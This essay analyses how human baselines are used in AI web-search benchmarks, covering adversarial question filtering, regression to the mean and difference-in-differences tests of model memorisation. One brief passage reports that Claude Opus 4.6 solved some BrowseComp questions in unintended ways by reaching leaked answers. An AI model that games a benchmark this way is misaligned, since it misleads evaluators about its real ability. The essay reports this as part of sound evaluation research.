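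Comparing people and models on different sets of questions has just as large an effect in HyperBrowseComp. Aji and colleagues report that native speakers answered 15 of 30 questions correctly (50%), while Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 13 of the same 30 (43%). People lead by 7 points on these questions, but the lead would appear to be 18 points if their score were compared with the model's 31.7% on the whole benchmark. The 30 questions were in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese only, while the full benchmark covers 13 languages.

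Matching allows a further comparison that Lee and colleagues don't report. They give the number of questions that people solved and the number that GPT-5.5 solved, but not the number that both solved. That leaves the four possible outcomes open within these limits:

| Who solved the question | If people and the model never solved the same one | If the model solved everything people did |
|---|---|---|
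| Both | 0 | 9 |
| Only people | 9 | 0 |
| Only GPT-5.5 | 26 | 17 |
| Neither | 25 | 34 |

Anywhere in this range, the model's overall lead in these attempts is very unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, uses only the questions on which people and the model had different outcomes. If the two were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 26 would then occur about 0.6% of the time, and one as uneven as 0 to 17 far less often. The lead comes almost entirely from the hand-written questions. On the synthetic ones, the split is somewhere between 8 to 11 and 0 to 3, and neither would be unusual if people and the model were equally good.

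Other conclusions need the missing counts. If people and the model never solved the same question, together they solved 35 of the 60, and a person working with the model might do much better than the model alone. If the model solved everything that people did, people solved nothing that it missed. If human and model difficulty were unrelated within each set, they would have about three solved questions in common. An overlap close to nine would mean that human difficulty predicts model difficulty well, and an overlap of zero would mean that people and the model have different strengths.

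The number of questions that nobody solved is also unknown, but it is between 25 and 34. These questions are the most worth rechecking for faults. Lee and colleagues could supply all of this from their existing data by publishing the participant's and the model's outcomes on each question.

In Aji and colleagues' HyperBrowseComp study, people solved 7 questions that the model missed, and the model solved 5 that people missed. Two equally good solvers would produce a split at least this uneven about three quarters of the time, so the human lead of two questions is no evidence that people are better.

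### Few people and many questions

The intervals above assume that attempts are independent, but in these studies four or six people made all of them. A very good searcher would tend to score higher across all their attempts, so the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show.

None of the three BrowseComp-style studies above gives a solve rate for each participant, but *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) gives some idea of the likely spread. Four people carried out tasks on websites, and on their first attempts at the ordinary version of each task, they succeeded 60%, 74%, 83% and 89% of the time. With about 35 tasks each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of around 7 points between four equally able people. The actual standard deviation is about 12 points, so the participants probably differed in ability, although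 some of the spread may be because they didn't all do the same tasks.

Statisticians use the design effect to correct for this. If each person makes m attempts, it equals

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between people. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. For the four website users, ρ works out at about 0.06. An estimate from four people is very rough, and web-search questions may differ from website tasks, but it shows how much the correction can matter.

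| Study | Attempts per person | Total attempts | Equivalent independent attempts | Interval before | Interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoBrowseComp | 100 | 600 | about 90 | 19–25% | 15–32% |
| K-BrowseComp | about 15 | 60 | about 33 | 8–26% | 7–31% |

This correction makes EvoBrowseComp's 600 attempts equivalent to about 90 independent ones. Its interval becomes much wider, while K-BrowseComp's changes less because each participant attempted far fewer questions. If 60 people had each attempted ten questions, the 600 attempts would be equivalent to about 400 independent ones. A benchmark maker who can pay for a fixed number of hours would learn more by recruiting more people than by giving each person more questions. It costs more to recruit and train 60 people than six, which may be why nobody has done it for these benchmarks.

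Claude Opus 4.8 still leads people on EvoBrowseComp after this correction, as does GPT-5.5 on K-BrowseComp, since their scores of 42% and 43% lie above the wider human intervals. The two human rates, 22% and 15%, can't be ranked against each other, because their intervals overlap almost completely and one group had four times as long as the other.

A small sample can be enough to show a difference between people and a model when the gap is wide. In *MERRIN* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose evidence includes images, video and audio, five undergraduates attempted 50 randomly selected questions using ordinary web search without AI. They scored 71.4%, with a Wilson interval of roughly 58% to 82%. The better of two search setups with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.1%. The students made an average of 2.9 searches per question, compared with 9.1 for the model in that setup. Questions that people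 can answer with about three searches are very different from those they fail to solve in two hours. Here, the difficulty for the model seems to lie more in choosing and understanding the sources than in finding an obscure page.

Breaking a small study into groups quickly uses up whatever precision it had. Aji and colleagues report the results of their 30 attempts by language:

| Language | People | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Mean time | Median time |
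|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 40 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Thai | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 160 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Vietnamese | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 69 minutes | 58 minutes |

These results do not establish that the Thai questions were the hardest for people. The Wilson interval for 3 of 10 runs from 11% to 60%, which overlaps with the interval for 6 of 10, from 31% to 83%. Differences in skill between the speakers of each language could also produce this pattern, as Aji and colleagues acknowledge. The times are also inconclusive. For the mean to be 160 minutes when the median is 60, the five longest Thai attempts must have averaged more than four hours. A few very persistent participants, or a few who left the clock running, would be enough to explain the difference.

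## Questions selected because people or models failed them

The benchmark makers had people or models attempt draft questions before measuring any solve rate, and rewrote or dropped the ones that proved too easy. The final questions are therefore not a random sample of hard searches, and a low score on them partly reflects this screening.

### Four screening rules

Wang and colleagues report in *LakeQA* that BrowseComp's question writers tried up to five simple searches and the leading models at the time on each draft question, and revised it if another person found the answer within ten minutes.

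Writers for *LiveBrowseComp* had to check that the answer did not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question. Three people who had not written the question then tried to answer it by web search. *LiveBrowseComp* dropped the question if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

Wang and colleagues had six models answer the EvoBrowseComp questions to check whether any had more than one correct answer. They also used the results to remove easy questions, discarding any that all six models answered correctly (the paper's wording is "more than five").

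The synthetic questions in K-BrowseComp went through the most elaborate process. Lee and colleagues had an AI agent draft each question from a Korean web page and put it through three tests. The answer must not turn up in a few web searches, a model given the full page must be able to answer, and two target models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, must both fail with search but without the page. If a draft failed a test, the agent revised it, for up to four rounds in total. Of 268 candidates, 100 passed, 45 of them only after revision. Most of the 168 rejects had answers that search turned up directly, and 66 of the rejects could be solved by at least one target model.

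These rules differ greatly in strictness. Let p be the chance that one screener solves a question under the screen's conditions. If the screeners' results are independent, the chance that the question remains after one round is as follows:

| p | BrowseComp: one person fails, 1 − p | K-BrowseComp synthetic: two models both fail, (1 − p)² | LiveBrowseComp: three people all fail, (1 − p)³ | EvoBrowseComp: at least one of six models fails, 1 − p⁶ |
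|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 81% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 49% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 47% |

A question that people solve half the time has a one in eight chance of getting into LiveBrowseComp. EvoBrowseComp's rule removes few questions other than the easiest. It is somewhat stricter than the table indicates, because the six models tend to succeed on the same questions, so they all succeed together more often than they would if their results were independent.

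Repeated revision makes K-BrowseComp's rule more lenient. If each target model has a 50% chance of solving a draft, both fail 25% of the time. Even if the agent's revisions didn't change the difficulty, there would be a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) that both models fail together in at least one of four rounds. Some of the 45 revised questions may have passed this way, though others probably became harder.

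LiveBrowseComp's screen removes questions that people solve quickly but keeps many that take them longer, because p is the chance of success within 30 minutes. For example, a question that people solve 5% of the time in 30 minutes and 70% of the time in two hours has an 86% chance of surviving the screen.

### What a three-person screen leaves behind

Suppose a benchmark maker starts with 90 sound drafts, 30 at each of p = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. On average, people solve 30% of them within the screening time. The three-person screen keeps about 22 of the hardest group, 10 of the middle group and 4 of the easiest, or 36 in total.

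The screeners solved none of these 36 questions in time, since otherwise the questions would not be there. New people of the same ability would solve about 20% of them in the same time. In general, the expected solve rate on the survivors is

E[p(1 − p)³] / E[(1 − p)³],

where E is the average over all the drafts.

The screen has therefore made the set harder, lowering the solve rate for new people from 30% to 20%. But the set is easier than the screeners' solve rate of zero suggests, since some questions stayed in because three people happened to fail them. This is an example of regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result that is partly due to chance, later results tend to be closer to the average.

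Faulty questions are especially likely to pass such a screen. If the maker's pool also contains ten questions with wrong answer keys, nobody gives the expected answers, so all ten pass. Their share rises from 10% of the drafts to 22% of the final set. A stricter screen therefore needs a better check of the evidence. In LiveBrowseComp, the verifiers who retrace the evidence also look for other valid answers.

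The same problem affects screening by models. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,500 very hard academic questions. They rejected submissions that leading models could answer, and expert reviewers checked the rest. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of the physics questions, which found wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16. The error rate may differ in other subjects. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so a filter based on model failures keeps the question.

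### Measuring again with fresh attempts

Regression to the mean can easily look like a real effect. SkillsBench, a benchmark for coding agents, compares agents' results with and without written instructions called skills. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 7,554 of its runs, with at most three runs per agent and task under each condition. Every run without skills succeeded in 259 combinations of agent and task, and 66 of these did worse with skills. None could have done better, so any chance variation in the results with skills would make the skills look harmful.

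Zhang and Long then tested a rule that uses an agent's score without skills to decide whether to give it the skills. The rule seemed to raise success by two to three points. It still seemed to add four to seven points when they removed any real effect by shuffling the labels for which runs had used skills. On runs that weren't used to make the decision, they found no significant gain. The apparent benefit came from using the same lucky and unlucky runs to make the choice and to judge it.

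Measuring the selected questions again with new attempts avoids this. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, selected problems of medium difficulty using eight runs of each. The average solve rate was 52.2% in those runs and 55.2% in 128 new ones. The average changed little because the selection aimed for the middle of the range, but the solve rates of individual problems spread out, and fewer problems were near the target difficulty than the first eight runs had suggested. A benchmark maker who keeps only failed questions selects from one end of the range, so the average can change a lot.

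### Why a filter model can't have a fair score

Running the model again removes the effect of luck, but the filter has also selected the questions that suit the model least. Suppose a model never solves 50 of 100 drafts, solves 20 of them half the time and always solves the other 30. Its pass@1 is 40%. If the maker runs the model once and keeps only the questions it fails, about 60 remain, and on a second run it solves about 5 of them, or 8%. Another model with the same pass@1 but unrelated strengths would still score 40% on those 60 questions. The two models would therefore score 32 points apart on the benchmark, even though they were equally good on the drafts. Real models share many strengths, so the gap would usually be smaller.

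Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 language models and four sets of questions about everyday language and situations. They used each model in turn as the filter. They had simple classifiers answer the questions from that model's internal representations, and removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

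When a model was used to filter the questions, it fell several places in the ranking unless it was among the weakest, and none rose. The choice of filter model also changed the order of the other models. On one set, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, filtering with the strongest model lowered every score to 45% or less. With scores so close together, a few questions can change the ranking. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model to measure difficulty. Their models were small by today's standards and did no searching, so the size of the effect may be different for agents.

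Lee and colleagues follow this advice and give no synthetic score for GPT-5.4-mini. They do score GPT-5.5, from the same developer.

| Model | Hand-written questions | Synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | not scored |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| K-EXAONE | 10.3% | 13.0% |

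GPT-5.5 scored 20 points lower on the synthetic questions than on the hand-written ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 8 points lower, while the two weakest models in the table gained about 3. If GPT-5.5 tends to fail the same questions as GPT-5.4-mini, the filter puts it at a disadvantage. But a stronger model's score also has more room to fall. The synthetic questions are also longer, and a third of them concern science, technology and academia, compared with 7% of the hand-written ones. Each synthetic score has a sampling error of up to about nine points either way. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of GPT-5.5's drop is due to weaknesses it shares with GPT-5.4-mini.

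One way to check for such a bias is to compare models from the families used in the filter with models from other families. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, compares 15 models from its filter's five families with three general-purpose models from other families. This works best if the two groups had similar scores before filtering, because otherwise a difference in ability can look like bias.

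In EvoBrowseComp, the two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6, were not among the six filter models. Qwen3.5-397B, which was, scored 42.0% in English, compared with 44.8% for Opus 4.6. The filter probably explains little of that gap, because it removed only questions that all six models had solved, and Opus 4.6 would probably have solved most of those too. If the filter removed 5% of the candidates and Opus 4.6 could solve nine in ten of them, putting them back would narrow the gap only from 2.8 points to 2.2. The separate rule against shared wrong answers raises the filter models' scores, since it removes questions they got wrong.

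### Questions that are harder for models than for people

Filtering on model failure also distorts the comparison with people. Suppose that people and a model each solve 50 of 100 draft questions, including 30 that both solve. Each then solves 20 that the other misses. If the maker keeps only the 50 questions that the model failed, people solve 20 of them, or 40%, and the model solves none, even though the two tied on the full set. Keeping only the 50 that people failed reverses the scores.

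Models can fail for reasons that would hardly trouble a person. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) draws on experience as a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one case, GPT-5 opened a file in an ordinary interactive text editor and got stuck because it couldn't operate the editor. Conversely, a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. Bercovich considers testing against models the best available way to diagnose difficulty, but advises benchmark makers to run a task in batches of five and read the records of the failures to see whether the task is hard or unfair.

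K-BrowseComp's synthetic questions are meant to target such weaknesses. For 59 of the 100, the recorded failures include misreading a table, list or similarly structured page. In one case, a model reached the right online repository but copied the wrong file size. A person who got that far would probably have read the correct number. This may be why people solved 8 of 30 synthetic questions but only 1 of 30 hand-written ones. Lee and colleagues consider the result consistent with a set designed to defeat models.

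Keeping only the questions that models fail doesn't always favour people. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models left more questions on which human labellers had disagreed. Some of these may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and people will do badly on them too.

### The case for filtering, and METR's objection

Without filtering, a benchmark can consist mostly of questions that every model answers correctly. Phan and colleagues built their exam because leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of how results change when users switch models, points out that a question every model always gets right, or always gets wrong, carries no information about such changes. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a formula in which a question's value depends on how close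 its difficulty is to the ability of the best models, so easy questions contribute less as those models improve.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Two models solve all the easy questions, but one solves 12 of the hard ones and the other solves 8. Their scores are 92% and 88%, a gap of about one standard error, which could easily be chance. With 100 hard questions, the same abilities would give scores of 60% and 40%, a gap of nearly three standard errors, so the same number of runs would give much stronger evidence that the models differ.

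METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmark makers often select tasks on which current models do poorly relative to people, which biases comparisons with human performance. It cites *Humanity's Last Exam* as an example. A filtered set can still be an efficient way to compare models that played no part in the filter, even if it is a poor basis for claims about whether models are better than people.

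BrowseComp is biased against both people and models, because its question writers screened the questions against both. The model filter reflects what the models of 2025 could not do, so its effect fades as models improve, and the leading models now answer most of the questions. The effect of the ten-minute human check remains, because what people find hard changes much less.

Benchmark makers could measure the distortion by having people and models attempt a random sample of the rejected questions too. On K-BrowseComp's synthetic questions, GPT-5.5 led people by 10 points (37% to 27%). Suppose people could solve half of the 168 rejected questions and GPT-5.5 could solve 80%. Over all 268 candidates, people would then score 41% and the model 64%, a lead of 23 points. Some rejected questions may be badly formed, but a few dozen extra attempts would be enough to replace these two invented figures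 with rough estimates.

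## Using human results to compare two benchmarks

Human results can also serve as a control when researchers compare models' scores on two benchmarks. If models do much worse on a new benchmark than on an old one but people do equally well on both, the drop is less likely to be due to harder questions. In May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* used this argument to conclude that BrowseComp scores depend heavily on models' prior knowledge.

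Each of the team's 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The team took these facts from six regularly updated sources on news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and filtered out widely reported events. One question asks for a film made by two production companies, one of them named after a 1970s method in which every budget starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary from March 2026, which a model trained earlier is unlikely to know.

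### What models answer without finding evidence

The team first tested six models without tools on four older benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, *Humanity's Last Exam* and GAIA, a test of general assistants. The share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in four tries averaged 38.9%, ranging from 20.4% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro on BrowseComp) to 62.0% (Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH). On LiveBrowseComp, the share was below 2% for every model.

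These are best-of-four results, and MiniMax M2.5's 44.5% on BrowseComp could correspond to as little as 11% on a single try.

BrowseComp-Plus has a fixed document collection and labels the documents that support each answer. In an evidence-blocking test, the team removed those documents, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones for models to search. The models answered an average of 6.2% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools.

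The team concludes that models use search mainly to confirm guesses, and do badly when they find no confirmation. The search records offer some support for this. In more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search did return supporting evidence, models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

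The instructions may explain part of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2%. The closed-book prompt included an instruction to make a best guess when uncertain, while the standard search prompt included one to avoid unsupported speculation. A model following the search prompt would be right to drop an answer it couldn't support. If models abandon correct guesses after reading misleading documents, they are relying heavily on search results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they rely mostly on memory.

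### The fall in search scores

With search, 11 models averaged 64.4% on BrowseComp and 35.9% on LiveBrowseComp. The abstract reports drops of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in the published scores range from 13.8 points (DeepSeek v3.2) to 35.8 points (Seed 2.0).

The models' ranking also changed. The team reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, but only 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. Most of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which moved from last place to sixth. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores gives 0.77 for all 11 models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2.

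That model's BrowseComp score may not be comparable with its LiveBrowseComp score. Its results on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, 51.4% and 65.0%, are identical to those Wang and colleagues copied from developers' reports in their EvoBrowseComp paper. If the LiveBrowseComp team copied them too, the model's unusually small drop in score may come from a change of harness. The order of the top four models on LiveBrowseComp is also uncertain, because their scores are within 3.2 points of each other and, with 335 questions, each could have a sampling error of up to five points either way.

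The closed-book results make it possible to estimate how much of the fall comes from losing recalled answers. Let S be a model's BrowseComp score with search, and C the share of questions it answered at least once without tools. If the model always solves those questions when it can search, its score on the remaining ones is

(S − C) / (1 − C).

This assumption attributes as much of the BrowseComp score as possible to the questions that the model could recall.

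| Model | No tools (C) | Evidence blocked | BrowseComp with search (S) | Estimate for questions not recalled | LiveBrowseComp with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 29% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 50% | 31.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 58% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 50% | 38.3% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 48% | 28.5% |
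| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 51% | 30.5% |

Recalled answers could account for almost all of MiniMax M2.5's fall. The other five models fell by 23 to 34 points, of which recalled answers account for at most 10 to 13. The estimate is rough because the no-tools column covers only the BrowseComp-Plus questions, and four tries may miss some of what a model knows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, answered with its extended reasoning switched off.

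The rest of the fall could come from partial knowledge. A model that can't recall an answer may still know which festival or company a clue probably refers to, and such knowledge is less useful for obscure events from the last few months. Or the new questions may be harder to answer by searching, a possibility the team's human study addresses.

### The human check as a difference of differences

For this study, the team recruited people who had not written any of the questions. Each person attempted questions from both benchmarks using only web search, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, and took similar amounts of time on both.

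The argument compares two changes. The human change estimates how much harder or easier the new questions are, and subtracting it from the model's change should leave the effect of losing prior knowledge. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. For GPT-5.4, which fell from 72.1% to 43.2%, the result in percentage points is

(43.2 − 72.1) − (31 − 30) = −28.9 − 1 = −29.9.

The same calculation in log-odds uses ln(p / (1 − p)) in place of each solve rate p:

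(−0.27 − 0.95) − (−0.80 + 0.85) = −1.22 − 0.05 = −1.27.

GPT-5.4's odds of solving a LiveBrowseComp question are 28% of the odds predicted from the human results (e^−1.27 = 0.28). The predicted score is about 73% on either scale.

Both versions rely on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that without the loss of prior knowledge, the model's score would have changed by as much as people's did. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that this assumption can hold on every scale only in special cases, such as when neither group would have changed anyway. The review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that if the assumption holds for raw values, it generally won't hold for their logarithms.

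The choice of scale hardly matters here because the human solve rate barely changed. If it had fallen from 30% to 5%, calculating in percentage points would predict 47% for GPT-5.4, and its actual score of 43.2% would look slightly low. Calculating in log-odds would predict 24%, and the same score would look surprisingly high.

EvoBrowseComp also uses recent facts, but has no human control of this kind. Without tools, the 12 models tested scored between 0% and 9% on its English questions. With search, the three models that Wang and colleagues compare across the two benchmarks scored 23 to 28 points lower on EvoBrowseComp's English questions than on BrowseComp. However, the BrowseComp scores come from developers' own tests, and EvoBrowseComp's limit of 40 tool calls may have lowered its scores. Nobody in its human study attempted BrowseComp questions, so we can't subtract a change in human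 scores from the models' drop.

### How many attempts the argument needs

LiveBrowseComp doesn't report how many people took part, how many questions they attempted or how uncertain the two solve rates are. The table shows how precise the result for GPT-5.4 would be for three possible sample sizes, assuming that the attempts are independent and that the model attempted every question in both benchmarks.

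| Human attempts per benchmark | 95% interval in points | 95% interval in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −54 to −6 | −2.40 to −0.14 |
| 100 | −44 to −16 | −1.92 to −0.62 |
| 300 | −39 to −21 | −1.70 to −0.84 |

Thirty attempts per benchmark would be just enough to show that GPT-5.4 lost more than people did. Even with 100 attempts, the size of the loss could be anywhere from 16 to 44 points. Each participant attempted both benchmarks, so differences in skill between participants largely cancel out, making the comparison more reliable than either solve rate alone.

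In an earlier study of the same kind, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The researchers also asked 14 people to solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and paid them according to how many they solved. The participants solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 new ones, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11.

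Zhang and colleagues also tested two models released before GSM8k existed. These models could not have memorised its problems, and they scored about the same on both sets. This control doesn't depend on people and models finding the same problems hard. BrowseComp has no such control, because its questions are about facts that were already on the web when developers trained today's models.

### Whether training the writers built in the match

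LiveBrowseComp's question writers practised on ten BrowseComp questions to learn what difficulty to aim for, and the team then dropped any question that a tester solved within 30 minutes. The human solve rates are therefore similar partly by design. A deliberate match can still serve as a control, but the 31% solve rate doesn't show that questions about recent facts are naturally as hard as BrowseComp's.

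Matching becomes a problem when researchers judge it by the same measurements they used to select the questions. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found this problem in ImageNet-v2, a remake of the image recognition benchmark ImageNet. Its makers showed each image to about ten people, asked whether a label fitted, and selected new images for which the share who said yes matched that of the old images. Many of the selected images had a high share partly by chance.

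In the first measurements, average approval was 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new people per image, the averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new images were harder to recognise. Models had scored 11.7 points lower on the new images. Correcting for the bias left only 3.6 points of that drop unexplained.

The LiveBrowseComp team avoided this error by recruiting new people for the final comparison instead of reusing the screening results.

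### People have prior knowledge too

The team found that models depend on prior knowledge, and says that human searchers do not. The claim about humans is unlikely to be strictly true. Someone who knows a lot about films will recognise some of the clues in BrowseComp, but probably fewer clues about an obscure film released last month.

If people also lost some of this advantage and still solved 31%, the new questions must be a little easier to search for in other ways. Suppose losing prior knowledge lowered people's score by five points. The new questions would then be six points easier otherwise, GPT-5.4's loss from missing knowledge would be about 35 points instead of 30, and the published comparison would understate the effect of memory.

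The error could also go the other way. Participants had lived through the 90 days, so a sports fan might remember a recent match that was not in any model's training data. The team preferred obscure events, which makes this less likely, but sport is one of its sources. Asking participants to write down their best guess before searching would have measured both effects, but added a few minutes per question.

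### Equal difficulty for people may not mean equal difficulty for models

Two sets of questions can have the same human solve rate for different reasons. One may be hard because the solver has to check hundreds of candidates, and the other because the key page is badly indexed or loads data that a model's browsing tool can't read. A model can check candidates much faster than a person, so it would do better on the first set. If BrowseComp has more questions with many candidates and LiveBrowseComp has more with awkward pages, models would score lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp even if memory didn't help them on either.

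The same pattern can have another cause. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, found that trained people were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-v2, while every model did worse on the new images. Engstrom and colleagues' work suggests that most of the drop came from the new images being harder to recognise, although the trained people's scores didn't show this difference. The reasoning used in the LiveBrowseComp comparison would instead lead to the conclusion that the new images were no harder and that the models had lost some special advantage they had on the old ones.

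The published results make some other explanations unlikely, including the mix of topics. The appendix gives GPT-5.4's scores in five areas, which range from 39% in society and culture to 48% in films. No weighting of those areas could raise the overall score above 48%, which is 24 points below the model's BrowseComp score.

Faulty questions don't explain much of the difference either, because they lower both human and model scores. BrowseComp certainly has some, and *FineVerify* (2026) corrected errors even in BrowseComp-Plus, which human checkers had already reviewed. If 10% of BrowseComp questions were faulty and none of LiveBrowseComp's were, the difference for GPT-5.4 would grow from −29.9 to about −35 points. If the percentages were reversed, it would shrink only to about −29.

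Models may also find leaked BrowseComp answers while searching, which would raise their scores even if they had memorized nothing. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such leaks inflate scores by up to 4% on six medical benchmarks. BrowseComp could be more or less exposed. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, running as several agents, had solved 11 BrowseComp questions in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Leaks of this size would explain very little of a 29-point fall.

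### What would settle the matter

A decisive test would vary only what models know about a question. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat et al., 2025) does this with two collections of over 6,000 linked documents. One uses real names, and the other replaces them with invented ones, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The facts, links and questions otherwise match, so any difference in a model's score should come from its knowledge of the real names.

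Without documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and almost zero on those with invented names. A single search before answering widened the gap slightly, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini. When the model could alternate between reasoning and searching, the gap was 5.2 points smaller than without documents, but it remained. When Gu and colleagues gave the models all the relevant documents and some distractors, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Prior knowledge therefore seems to help mainly with finding the right documents, which fits the idea that partial knowledge raises BrowseComp scores. These were older models working on simpler questions, so the size of the gap may be different for newer models on harder questions.

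The documents in BrowseComp-Plus could support a similar experiment with harder questions. Researchers would rename the people, places and organisations throughout, then give each participant some questions with real names and different ones with invented names. If the human solve rate stayed the same and models' scores fell, the fall would directly measure how much prior knowledge helps models. If people also did worse, the drop in their solve rate would measure how much it helps people.

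With a human solve rate near 30%, about 330 attempts per version would measure the change in that rate to within seven percentage points. At up to two hours per attempt, both versions together would take at most 1,320 hours of work, or about $12,700 at the $9.60 an hour that LiveBrowseComp's annotators earned.

A version on the live web would be easier to build but less conclusive. The same writers could use the same six sources to write questions about equally obscure facts from, say, 2019, and put them through the same screening. This would remove differences in topic, writing style and selection between the older and recent questions, although search engines may still index old and new pages differently.

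The existing 335 questions will also become more useful for this purpose as they age. Developers are now training models on data from the spring of 2026, so those models may recall some of the answers. If recall matters as much as the team believes, new models should improve more on these questions than on a fresh set that people find equally hard.

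## Studies that give people and agents the same tools

In most studies so far, people searched with an ordinary browser, while models used whatever search service the benchmark maker had connected. Some of the gap between their solve rates may therefore come from the tools, and a reader who sees only those rates may mistake it for a difference in difficulty.

The results in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) show how large this effect can be. The paper introduces MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents, including annual reports, tax filings, arrest reports and restaurant menus. On the 500 test questions, people using a keyword search engine scored 82.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 77.7% with the same search engine, but only 49.6% with OpenAI's file-search service, which retrieves passages automatically. The gap between people using keyword search and GPT-5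 using file search has two parts:

82.2 − 49.6 = (82.2 − 77.7) + (77.7 − 49.6) = 4.5 + 28.1.

People and GPT-5 score only 4.5 points apart when both use keyword search. The other 28.1 points of the gap come from GPT-5's lower score with file search. People's scores might drop just as much, but nobody tested them with file search.

### 500 questions through one search engine

The MADQA team divided the test questions into 20 batches of 25 for people to answer. Both people and agents could search for keywords, exact phrases and combinations of terms. For each query, an agent received images of the five best-matching pages, and it had up to ten rounds to search and answer. One question asks for Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits between 2014 and 2019. No single document covers the whole period, so the solver has to find two reports and add up the figures.

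| Solver | All questions | Evidence on several pages of one document | Evidence in several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2% | 79.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 66.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6% | 66.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 60.1% | 74.0% |
| People given the right pages | 99.4% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

People and Gemini 3 Pro tied overall, but their tools differed slightly. People could open a whole document and turn its pages, whereas an agent could see another page only by searching for it. This may be why people led Gemini by 13 points when the evidence was on several pages of one document, but had no lead when it was spread across several documents. The choice of questions probably puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the team reserved a fifth of the test set for questions that almost none of 16 models, including these three, had solved.

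People took a median of two minutes per question and a mean of 3.3 minutes, or about 28 hours for all 500. They were right 86% of the time when they took less than a minute and 68% of the time when they took more than ten minutes. The paper has no running times for the keyword-search agents, so it compares effort in steps.

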